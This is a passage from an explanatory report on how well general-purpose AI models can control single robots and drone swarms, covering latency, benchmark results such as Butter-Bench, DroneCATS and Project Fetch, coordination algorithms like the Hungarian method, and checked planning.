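The latencies in the table come from the simulated runs. A full step on the Tello covers 1.5 metres in 2.5 seconds, so with a 3.5-second latency the drone averages at most 0.25 metres per second, only 0.1 metres per second faster than a target moving directly away from it. With a 0.6-second latency, it can average almost 0.5 metres per second. The video and command links add a further delay to every step, and Park and colleagues say this is why the frontier models lost moving targets that they could follow in simulation.

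The small model's overall lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash is only 11 successes to 9 out of 20, which could easily be chance. Its lead on moving targets, where it succeeded five times out of ten and Gemini never did, is less likely to be chance. The small model also had help that the frontier models didn't. Before fine-tuning, it had never declared arrival in these tests. To make the training data, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5, itself a frontier model, describe and mark the objects in public images with known distances, then used rules to work out the correct actions.

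A second simulator unintentionally tested how much latency matters, because it ran so slowly that one simulated second took about eleven real ones. When a model took four seconds to answer, only about 0.4 seconds passed in the simulation. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 46 to 71 per cent, while the fine-tuned small model's fell from 31 to 18. The scenery and image quality also differed, and each model flew only 28 episodes. But if latency explains most of the change, the frontier models can already work out what to do fairly well, and faster answers alone would make them fly much better.

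### Slow models with fast controllers

A common remedy is to let a fast conventional controller do the flying and consult the model only occasionally. Park and colleagues describe a system called Fly0, in which the model locates the target about once every two seconds and a planner works out the path 50 times per second. With this planner, the choice of model made hardly any difference. Fly0's developers tried four models, and the results were within 1.1 percentage points of one another.

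The model matters more when something in the surroundings is wrong. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that follows painted lines and reads directions from QR codes. Its conventional controller updates 30 to 50 times per second, while a general-purpose model examines camera images in the background and sends advice such as "turn left". The drone slows down while it waits for advice. If the drone has already passed the junction when the advice arrives, it flies back to where it took the picture.

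Without advice from a model, the conventional controller completed every mission when the QR codes were intact and none when the researchers damaged half of them. With advice from Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, the success rate on the damaged course was 78.6 per cent, even though the model took 5.6 seconds per answer. Moondream, a much smaller model, took 0.7 seconds, but only 1.4 per cent of its answers were in the format the controller could read, and the drone succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time. Sodre and colleagues conclude that latency is not the main obstacle in this design, because the controller keeps the drone stable while the model produces an answer.

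There is still a limit. In a companion study, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*, estimate how long the drone can wait before it strays too far to recover:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{e_{\max}}{v}$$

Here $e_{\max}$ is the largest error from which the drone can still recover and $v$ is its speed. The indoor corridors allow an error of about 2.5 metres, and the drone flies at 0.5 metres per second, so the limit is 5 seconds. On a desktop computer, Llama 3.2 Vision answered in 3.3 seconds and the drone completed every mission. On a laptop with too little graphics memory, the same model took about 31 seconds and the success rate fell to 31.2 per cent. At 15 metres per second, the same 2.5-metre margin would leave 0.17 seconds, although a drone flying high over open ground would have a much larger margin.

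The limit is approximate, since a latency of 5.6 seconds exceeds it and the drone still usually completed its mission by flying back. The exact success rates also need some caution, because for Moondream on an undamaged course, one of the two papers reports 95 per cent and the other 0 per cent, with the same latency and the same share of readable answers. The papers define success differently, which may explain the gap. The difference between damaged and undamaged markers is more convincing, because both results come from the same study and use the same definition.

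Engineers can also compensate for a delay they can measure. *UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs its model on a ground station and has the drone aim for a point further along the planned path when the delay is longer. This works as long as the path is still good when the drone gets there.

Another design replaces the conventional controller with a trained VLA. *ActiveFly-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a drone questions that it can't answer from where it starts, such as "What is under the tree?" A general-purpose model decides how to get a better view, for example by descending and tilting the camera up, and the VLA flies the drone. The best combinations succeeded in 47.8 to 49.4 per cent of cases, compared with 97.3 per cent for a person who did both the planning and the flying.

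Zhang and colleagues also replaced one half of the system at a time with a person. When a human pilot flew GPT-5.4's plans, success rose from 47.8 to 69.2 per cent. When a person made the plan and the VLA π0.5 flew it, success was 60.3 per cent. Neither half is reliable, and fixing only one still leaves the drone far less successful than a human. Replacing π0.5 with an older VLA cut the success rate to below 20 per cent with each of the three AI planners. Switching between AI planners while keeping π0.5 changed it by less than 3 points.

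### Judgement without time pressure

A few seconds of latency hardly matter for a wheeled robot delivering things around an office. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used such a robot to test how well general-purpose models make everyday decisions. The paper comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs such as running vending machines. The robot has a camera, a laser distance sensor and standard navigation software. The model can direct it to drive, turn, take a photo, go to a point on a map or message people in the office.

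The robot's job is to deliver butter, and the researchers test five parts of it separately. The robot has to find the packages by the door, work out which bag contains the butter (the one with a snowflake and a "keep refrigerated" label), notice that the recipient isn't at the expected place, wait until someone has taken the butter, and plan a long route in stages of no more than 4 metres. The sixth test is a complete delivery within 15 minutes. Each model attempted each test five times.

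Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts (40 per cent), followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37 per cent and GPT-5 at 30. Three people who operated the robot through a web page, with the same commands as the models and no prior knowledge of the building, averaged 95 per cent. With 30 attempts, Gemini's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 58 per cent, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The gap between them and the human operators is much too large to be due to chance.

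No model ever noticed that the recipient had moved and asked where they were. The models also rarely waited for the recipient to take the butter. Grok 4, for example, announced the delivery and drove the robot back to its charger six seconds later. In the route test, the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, through the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 60 per cent of those attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the robot drifted around the corner after repeated failures. One model drove the robot up to a staircase to photograph it as a warning to the humans, and then drove it over the edge.

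Slow answers can't explain these failures, since the models completed successful runs faster than people did. Some of the scoring is debatable. Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, tried to get a closer look, lost sight of the bags and gave up. This counts as a failure, although checking was reasonable. All the models tested date from 2025, and Claude and Gemini have both had newer versions since. Current models may do better, but a jump from 0 to 100 per cent at noticing that a person is missing would be more surprising.

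### Having the model write the software

In the other approach, the model does its work before the robot starts moving. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The researchers were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to the dog, read its camera and laser sensor, and write a program to drive it. The last task was to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

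The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where there were several possible methods and some of the advice online was wrong. The other team discarded the easiest method early on, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously, though the team with Claude got it to find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

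The study lasted one day and involved only two teams, and Anthropic acknowledges that its staff are not typical. They use Claude every day, so working without it may have slowed one team more than it would slow other people. The study also measured how much Claude helps humans, not what it can do alone. When the organisers tried the tasks beforehand with Claude Opus 4.1 and no human help, the model got stuck connecting to the robot.

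Newer models no longer need that help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase, published in June, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone in three trials, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. With a fifth task included, which the team without Claude never finished, Opus 4.7 averaged 12 minutes 7 seconds, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as that team.

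The humans in this comparison were using the robot for the first time, so the result does not mean that Claude is 19 times faster than a robotics engineer. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on only one type of robot. But less than a year earlier, the best Claude model couldn't connect to the robot dog without help, and Anthropic says it made no special effort to improve robotics in between. This is strong evidence that general improvements in a model's coding can make it much better at setting up an unfamiliar robot.

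Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program lined the dog up behind the ball to knock it home, but the dog then pushed with too little control. People using the handheld controller had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching where it rolled and correcting each push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched it autonomously, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think, but have not shown, that current Claude models could very likely succeed with more time and supporting software.

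### What the dog already knew how to do

In Project Fetch, the manufacturer's software kept the robot dog balanced and moved its legs. Claude's program only had to send commands such as "walk forward", and Ilie and colleagues stress that none of the tasks required lower-level control. Without such software, a model would have to determine how the robot responds to its motors, estimate the robot's position and speed from noisy sensors, and design a controller that corrects errors quickly.

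Many drones use a PID controller for this last part. It computes a correction $u$ from the error $e$, the difference between where the robot should be and where it is:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Suppose a drone is 2 metres too low. The first term adds thrust in proportion to those 2 metres. The second grows while the drone stays too low, which helps if it is carrying something heavy. The third reduces the thrust as the drone approaches the right height, so that it doesn't overshoot. The engineer, or the model, has to choose the three constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. A cheap chip can then repeat the calculation hundreds of times per second, so the model can take seconds or hours to choose the constants.

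Choosing constants that work in a simulator is easier than choosing ones that still work with a heavier load or a worn motor. Legged robots are even harder to control, and usually need a trained neural network. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that, in its tests, Claude could not yet train one for a simulated four-legged robot without human help. Opus 4.7 came out after that report and may do better.

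### Fast programs and unforeseen events

A program written in advance avoids most latency problems, but like other narrow systems it performs badly in situations its author didn't foresee. In the first phase of Project Fetch, the team with Claude trained its detector to look for green balls, which worked well until someone put the team's ball on green artificial grass. The conventional controller in the study of damaged QR codes failed for a similar reason. It kept flying steadily, within 0.8 metres of its path, but it had no instructions for a code it couldn't read.

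A model that stays involved during the mission may notice unexpected events. This can help a lot even when the model is slow, as the 78.6 per cent success rate with damaged codes shows. But models can also miss ordinary surprises. In Butter-Bench, all six models failed in all five attempts to notice that a recipient had left their desk. Having a model choose every action therefore always adds latency, but only sometimes brings the expected advantage in unusual situations.

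Engineers could also ask the model to rewrite the program whenever conditions change. Opus 4.7's times suggest that a simple change, such as reading a different sensor, might take minutes. That would be fast enough between missions, but too slow for a drone that has just lost sight of a car. The Pentagon requires a human to review AI-generated changes to a weapon's safety-critical functions, which would add time. Someone would also have to test each new version on the physical robot, because a program can put a robot dog in the right place behind a ball and still fail to bring the ball back.

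## Directing many robots at once

General-purpose models still make many mistakes when controlling one robot. Directing a force of 100 also requires deciding what each robot should do so that their work fits together. But much of this coordination doesn't require general intelligence, and engineers have had algorithms for it for decades.

### Coordination without general intelligence

In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds flock convincingly if each one follows three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match the neighbours' average speed and direction, and steer towards their average position. A drone following these rules only has to track the few drones around it, so its workload is about the same in a group of 20 as in a group of 2,000.

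Robots can also agree on a number without a leader. In a consensus algorithm, each robot repeatedly shifts its own estimate towards those of the robots it can hear:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \varepsilon\sum_{j\in N_i}(x_j - x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is robot $i$'s estimate, $N_i$ is the set of robots it receives estimates from, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Suppose three boats measure the river's current at 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1 metres per second, all three exchange estimates, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. After one round their estimates are 1.3, 1.46 and 1.74, and after a few more they are all close to the average, 1.5. But if one boat's estimate is stuck, the others' estimates will gradually move towards it.

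Software can divide jobs among robots by auction. It announces a job, each robot bids an estimate of what the job would require (such as the minutes it needs to get there), and the lowest bidder gets the job. If the winner breaks down, the software auctions the job again. This takes little communication, but in a simple auction the division of jobs depends on the order in which they come up and may not be the best one.

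Finding the best one is called the assignment problem. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of robot $i$ doing task $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if robot $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ robots and $n$ tasks, the problem is

$$\min_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j} x_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_{i} x_{ij}=1,\quad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

The constraints mean that every robot gets exactly one task and every task gets exactly one robot. Suppose three drones have to watch three places at the bridge, with these flight times in minutes:

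| | North bank | South bank | Deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Always picking the shortest remaining flight sends A to the north bank and C to the deck, which leaves B with an eight-minute flight to the south bank. The three flights total 14 minutes.

A better method starts by subtracting the smallest number in each row from that row. The rows become (0, 1, 5), (0, 5, 6) and (2, 1, 0). The smallest number in the south bank column is now 1, so the method subtracts 1 from that column too, which gives (0, 0, 5), (0, 4, 6) and (2, 0, 0). These subtractions lower the total time of every possible assignment by the same amount, so they don't change which one is best. The method then picks one zero in each row and column. B has only one zero, at the north bank, so A goes to the south bank and C to the deck, for a total of 3 + 3 + 4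 = 10 minutes. The subtracted amounts also add up to 10, and none of the remaining numbers is negative, so no assignment can take less.

Larger tables usually need some further steps, and the full procedure is called the Hungarian algorithm. Matching 100 robots to 100 tasks has 100! possible answers, or about 9.3 × 10^157, but the algorithm doesn't check them one by one. Its number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of robots. For 100 robots, that is on the order of a million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

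The problem gets hard again when some tasks have to wait for others or need several robots at once. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues at Peking University and elsewhere gave a commercial solver three tasks of five steps each to divide among five robots, and it needed more than 600 seconds. Even if each step needed only one robot, there would be 5^15, or about 30 billion, ways to assign the steps before considering their order. Their own system avoids this by planning only about 16 steps at a time, which takes 0.6 seconds on average, and replanning as conditions change.

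All these methods also need someone to supply the tasks. If a drone discovers a footbridge upstream that isn't on the map, the force may have a fourth place to watch. But the Hungarian algorithm will still find the best assignment for the old table, which doesn't include the footbridge. A general-purpose model might help by deciding what belongs in the table and noticing when it is out of date.

*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of this. Its simulated robots look for objects and carry them to a central point, leaving virtual markers for one another as ants leave scent trails. In the usual version, seven numbers tuned in advance determine when a robot follows a marker, returns to an old spot or gives up. In the new version, GPT-5-mini makes those choices and conventional software drives the robots.

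Teams of 4 to 10 robots collected more objects with the model than with the usual version in 33 of 36 setups, and 70 per cent more on average. The gain was 142 per cent when the objects lay in clusters and only 19 per cent when they were scattered at random. The gains were partly due to the researchers having tuned the usual version for just one setup, though the model did better in that setup too. The model could also send a robot back to an old spot after a failed search, which the usual version couldn't. The model took 6.6 seconds on average to answer, but each robot needed an answer only about once a minute.

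### One pilot for four drones, or a commander

The strongest evidence on general-purpose models directing several robots comes from DroneCATS, in which Park and colleagues also tested groups of four simulated drones. They compared two arrangements. In one, a single model receives all four camera images and returns four actions at once. In the other, the model acts as a commander and writes an order for each drone, such as "go to the sign at the far left and read it". Four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, called sub-agents, then fly one drone each, just as in the single-drone tests.

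There were three tasks, with ten episodes each. In the easiest, the drones have to find the one car out of four with a given number plate. In the next, four corridors each end in a sign, and a drone has to reach the right one. The hardest involves reading three numbers and adding them. All nine models that had no special training for drones did better as commanders than as pilots:

| Model | Flying all four drones | Commanding four sub-agents | Hardest task, as commander |
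|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 86.7% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 60.0% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0% |

Part of the gain for most models comes from handing the flying to another model. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 is the clearest comparison because it did the flying in both arrangements, and it still gained 23 points. The commanders also had a map of the area from above, and several could reason for longer, but neither advantage explains the whole gain. As a commander, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 73.3 per cent of episodes without extended reasoning and in 80 per cent without the map.

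Park and colleagues attribute the frontier models' gain mainly to more frequent decisions. When one model flies all four drones, every drone waits until the model has chosen all four actions. This takes about 7 seconds, so with Gemini 3.7 Flash the fleet moves about 8 times per minute. With a commander, it moves 29 times per minute because the sub-agents answer quickly and don't wait for one another.

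Some of these rates may be per drone and others totals for all four. With no commander, the four sub-agents made 74 moves per minute. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 takes about 2 seconds per decision, so a single drone can't make more than about 30 moves per minute, and the 74 must be a total. If the 29 is also a total, it is no higher than the 32 a single pilot achieves by moving four drones 8 times each. The commander's advantage would then come less from the number of moves than from each drone acting on an up-to-date picture.

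The sub-agents without a commander moved most often but succeeded in only 10 per cent of episodes on the hardest task. They found the right number plate every time, because that task needs no coordination. Small models acting as pilots had a different problem, which was giving several drones the same command. When Qwen3.5-27B told its four drones to fly somewhere, it gave them all the same point and distance 75 per cent of the time, even though their cameras showed different scenes.

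### Reading three signs and adding them up

In the hardest task, the drones have to find and read three red signs, add the numbers on them, and fly to a small sign at the far end of the corridor whose entrance shows the sum. No sub-agent can do this using only its own camera, because none sees what the others have read.

In a successful episode with Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5, the commander typically looks at the four camera views and the map, then sends the drones towards different signs. It looks again every few steps and whenever a sub-agent reports that it has arrived. As the drones reach the signs, the commander reads the numbers from their cameras and tells those drones to stay where they are. In one episode the numbers added up to 58, so the commander sent the fourth drone, which was still free, into the corridor marked 58.

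In all 16 successes by these two commanders, the correct sum appeared in their orders before a drone arrived. Other commanders often succeeded by luck. In an episode that Park and colleagues ran with all nine commanders, GPT-5 read the three signs but never added the numbers, while Gemini Robotics-ER 2 found the sum but failed to get a drone to the end of the corridor. A commander that gave orders only once, at take-off, never succeeded, as expected, since the right corridor isn't known at that point.

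The commander also has to think quickly enough. Each order lasts for six of a sub-agent's steps, and then the drone hovers until it gets a new one. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 took 14 to 21 seconds per answer, longer than its orders lasted, so the researchers had to use a lower setting. But with reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 5's success rate on this task fell from 80 to 40 per cent.

The physical version used two small DJI Tello drones indoors, with the numbers on three music stands and the possible sums on four chairs. In one flight, one drone read 5 and the other read 20 and 35, and the commander sent the first drone to the chair marked 60. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six flights, Claude Opus 5 in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one. With only six flights, Gemini's true success rate could be between about 44 and 97 per cent.

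The physical task was probably easier than the simulated one, perhaps because a drone could read the large numbers on the chairs from across the room. The commander had no map in the physical flights, yet the five successes look similar to the 80 per cent Gemini managed in simulation with a map. Without a map, it managed only 30 per cent in simulation. Of the nine failed physical flights, five failed because the drones didn't find and read all three numbers, and three because the commander misread or misadded them. Park and colleagues used two drones instead of four because each Tello runs its own Wi-Fi network, and more than two interfered with one another.

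Models that scored higher on general tests tended to be better commanders. Across the nine models without drone training, success as a commander had a rank correlation of 0.91 with scores on MME, which tests understanding of images and text, and 0.95 with scores on MM-IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about images. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.) Nine models is a small sample, and larger models tend to be better at everything, so these correlations don't show which ability matters.

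Training the Cosmos model on drone data made it a much better pilot. With Gemini 3.7 Flash in command, replacing the original Cosmos sub-agent with the fine-tuned version raised success on the number-plate task from 40 to 90 per cent. But as a commander, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only one of 30 episodes, fewer than before its training. Learning to fly better doesn't make a model better at commanding, but better general-purpose models may well become better commanders without being trained for it.

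### Turning an order into a checked plan

A commander that writes free text relies on its sub-agents to interpret the text. In other systems, the model writes a plan in a fixed format so that conventional software can check the plan before any robot moves.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a system for directing many robots at once with spoken or typed orders in several languages. The system translates the order into English, passes it through a safety filter and has a language model write a behaviour tree, a branching plan that sets out which actions the robots should take in order and what to try if one fails. A conventional program called a parser then rejects any tree that has the wrong structure or contains an action outside an approved list.

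Majeed and Majid compared eleven open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned one of the best, Falcon3-10B, on 2,063 artificial examples. On 50 new orders, fine-tuning raised the share of its trees that the parser accepted from 0 to 72 per cent. Showing the original model two examples in the prompt raised the share to 94 per cent, and doing both raised it to 98 per cent. But a tree in the correct format can still make the robots do the wrong thing. Majeed and Majid measured how closely the trees resembled reference answers, not how often they achieved the order's goal.

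*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models pass such checks when directing 20 simulated robots. The models fill in a structured plan, and a separate program works out the routes. On 44 test orders with five attempts each, models with 4 to 24 billion parameters running on a local computer passed 70.0 to 87.3 per cent of the time, and a hosted model with 397 billion parameters passed 93.2 per cent of the time. Forcing the output into a template sometimes lowered the pass rate, which fell from 87.3 to 19.1 per cent for one nine-billion-parameter model.

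Some correctly formatted plans had the wrong content. In five of 13 simulated missions, the model sent a second robot to collect cargo that another robot was already collecting. An added rule now removes the extra robot when it can be determined which one should continue. In another session, an operator asked for a column, but the model produced coordinates for robots side by side. The plan passed the checks and the robots lined up as specified, but they couldn't move off because the route planner found no path wide enough.

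The robots completed every task in all 18 missions in the main results, but this isn't a success rate, because Tuzov and colleagues report that they replaced two failed missions with successful ones after changing the software. A script with fixed assignments also finished the simpler mission faster than the language models did, averaging 204 simulated seconds compared with 252 and 260, so the model adds little when somebody already knows the tasks.

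Checks on format matter less if the model calls functions such as "take off" or "go to" while the drones are flying. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way, with ten simulated drones and ten runs per mission. GLM 4.7 did best overall. It covered an area in all ten runs when it could use a planning tool, and succeeded in nine of ten runs at collecting sensor readings and deciding whether to irrigate a field. Flying in a star formation was harder, partly because the researchers deliberately assigned drones to distant positions so that their paths would cross. GPT-5.2 had the best result on that mission, at 60 per cent.

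Many failures came from missed steps or wrong decisions rather than difficult flying. GPT-5.2 often reached the planned positions but then didn't land and switch off all the drones, which cut its success rate at covering an area to 20 per cent. In the irrigation mission, it collected every reading in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent. It had to irrigate if average humidity was at most 57 per cent or average temperature was at least 30 degrees, a rule that one line of conventional code would apply correctly every time.

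The planning tool made a large difference to some models. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 70 per cent of runs with it and none without it, even though the test without it had a much easier success criterion. Iannoli and colleagues also added reminders that appear when, for example, a model tries to end the mission with drones still in the air. They based these on failures they saw in earlier runs, so the reminders can't cover a failure that nobody has seen yet. The experiments don't include runs without the reminders, so it is unclear how much they helped.

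Chen and colleagues leave the least work to the language model. Formal rules determine which tasks must come before others, a language model proposes the steps for each task, and an optimisation program assigns the robots. With 40 simulated robots at a damaged chemical plant, this system completed 96 per cent of its tasks, while systems in which a language model did all the planning completed less than 26 per cent. Most of their errors were invalid steps or bad assignments, which conventional software can often prevent.

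A person also did much of the work. In one 11-minute mission, the operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. Without human verification of the plans, the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. In a trial with eight physical robots, three operators made about 16 inputs each in ten minutes, and all eight tasks succeeded. So much of the reliability in these systems comes from rules, planners and people. The language model does supply steps that nobody wrote down beforehand, but the 96 per cent figure doesn't measure how reliable it would be if it controlled the robots alone.

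### From four drones to thousands

Software can already coordinate large numbers of robots. Light shows fly thousands of drones along paths computed in advance, and in 2014 researchers at Harvard had 1,024 tiny robots arrange themselves into shapes using simple local rules. But no one has tested whether general-purpose models can direct thousands of robots whose tasks keep changing. In DroneCATS, the signs didn't move and nothing deliberately interfered with the drones. Success there shows that a model can divide a search and combine the results, which is part of commanding robots, but it provides little evidence about commanding a large force.

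About 700 software agents took part in a joint action in July 2026, according to an August 2026 report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This suggests that hundreds of agents can work towards a common goal, but it is weak evidence about robot armies, because software agents don't crash into one another, run out of battery or lose a radio link behind a hill, and one that fails can usually try again at once.

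Communication alone could become a bottleneck for robots. If every robot sends a message to every other, one round takes $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 12 for four robots and 999,000 for a thousand. A single commander needs only one report from each robot, but the reports in DroneCATS include pictures. At an assumed 50 kilobytes per picture and one round every ten seconds, a thousand robots would send 40 megabits per second. A good network can carry that, but the commander would also have to examine a thousand pictures each round, and nobody has shown that a current model can do this well.

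A chain of command reduces the load on each commander. If every commander directs four subordinates, 1,024 robots need 341 commanders in five levels. If each level takes ten seconds to rewrite an order, the order reaches the robots after 50 seconds, and a mistake near the top affects hundreds of them. Larger groups would need fewer levels but give each commander more to follow. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated warehouses in which a mixture of central and local models did better than either alone with more than a handful of robots. The physical trial by Chen and colleagues had such a structure, but with only three groups.

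The commanders also need to agree about what is happening. If two drones on opposite banks each report one lorry, they may have seen the same lorry or two different ones. A consensus algorithm averages their reports and gives one lorry in either case, so the system needs another way to tell which is true. In DroneCATS, a shared map raised the average success rate of three commanders on the hardest task from 23 to 57 per cent. That map was accurate, but a real force would have to build its own from reports that may be late or wrong.

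Status reports can conflict even with only 20 robots in a simulator. In one session that Tuzov and colleagues describe, the software reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting position. The planner had dropped that robot when it made a new plan, and the arrival check covered only the remaining robots. The final record marked the mission as unsuccessful, but in a larger force another commander might already have acted on the first report.

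Copies of one model can also make identical mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ robots fails with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two robots' failures is $\rho$. The average number of failures is $np$, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically varies, is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{np(1-p)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}$$

If 1,000 robots each have a 5 per cent chance of failure, 50 will fail on average. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 7, so 150 failures at once would practically never happen. If the correlation between any two robots' failures is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 69, and 150 failures would not be surprising.

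None of these studies measured that correlation, even though all four sub-agents in DroneCATS were copies of the same model. Using different models should lower it, but perhaps not by much if they were trained on similar data. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice for checking the first one's plans because it may well overlook the same error, whereas a conventional check tends to fail for different reasons.

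## Planning long tasks in unfamiliar settings

A conventional program can check a model's plan only if someone has written down what each action requires and what it changes. Researchers in automated planning have a standard way to do this. They describe the world as a state, which is a list of facts such as "the vehicle is on the south bank". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before a robot can carry it out, and effects, the facts that it adds or removes. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the new state is

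$$s' = \bigl(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\bigr) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action removes and $\text{add}(a)$ the facts that it adds. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A plan solves it if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate this with a truck that loads a package, drives to another city and unloads it. At the bridge, a wheeled vehicle might take a charged battery to the north bank in the same three steps:

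| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Vehicle and battery are on the south bank | Battery is on the vehicle |
| Drive across | Vehicle is on the south bank, deck is clear | Vehicle is on the north bank |
| Unload | Vehicle is on the north bank, battery is on the vehicle | Battery is on the north bank |

Suppose a wrecked car is blocking the deck and the planner ignores the precondition that the deck must be clear. The vehicle loads the battery, drives up to the wreck and stops. It can't cross to the north bank or unload there, so the last two steps fail because of one missed fact.

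Adding "clear the deck" fixes the plan only if that step comes at the right point. If the tracked machine that clears wreckage runs on that same battery, the vehicle can't load the battery until the machine has finished. Planning is hard largely because a step towards one goal can get in the way of another.

### Can language models plan on their own?

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but are still useful for suggesting plans and supplying approximate knowledge about the world. They proposed that a model suggest a plan and a separate program check it against a formal description of the problem. If the check fails, the model tries again.

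Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that people confuse knowledge about planning with the ability to make a plan that works. For example, a model may know that a blocked bridge needs clearing without working out that the clearing machine needs the battery on the truck. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a related criticism that in some of the reported successes the goals hardly interacted, and in others a person checked the model's plans and kept prompting it until one was acceptable.

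Much of the early evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Kambhampati's group released in 2022. Its best-known tasks involve rearranging stacks of blocks. In 2023 the group reported that GPT-4 averaged about 12 per cent across the domains tested. Models did even worse when the researchers disguised the names of objects and actions without changing the logic of the tasks. This suggested that the models relied heavily on familiar wording. But in 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved about 98 per cent of the ordinary block tasks and 53 per cent of the disguised ones.

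Those tasks were small, with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Each model received a formal description of the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but no tools. A conventional program then checked every plan. The researchers ran a second version in which random strings replaced all the names:

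| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's lead over the best conventional planner is small, but even matching it is a huge improvement on GPT-3.5. Memory of similar puzzles probably explains part of the result. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains even when random names replaced the ordinary ones, but it never recognised the other four. In those four, it still solved 134 tasks with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary names. This is good evidence that the model can reason about the structure of a problem it doesn't recognise.

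The results were uneven across the eight domains. In Rovers, where planetary vehicles gather samples and images and send back data, Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks, while a conventional planner called LAMA solved 34. Rovers is probably the closest of the eight domains to directing a force of robots.

The best language models can now plan by themselves, but their plans still need to be checked, because even Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. It also used far more computing power than the conventional planners, which typically need seconds on one processor core. A conventional planner is often the better choice if engineers already have a complete formal description of the bridge, while a language model is more useful when they have only an order in plain English and some camera images.

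### How long a task can a model complete?

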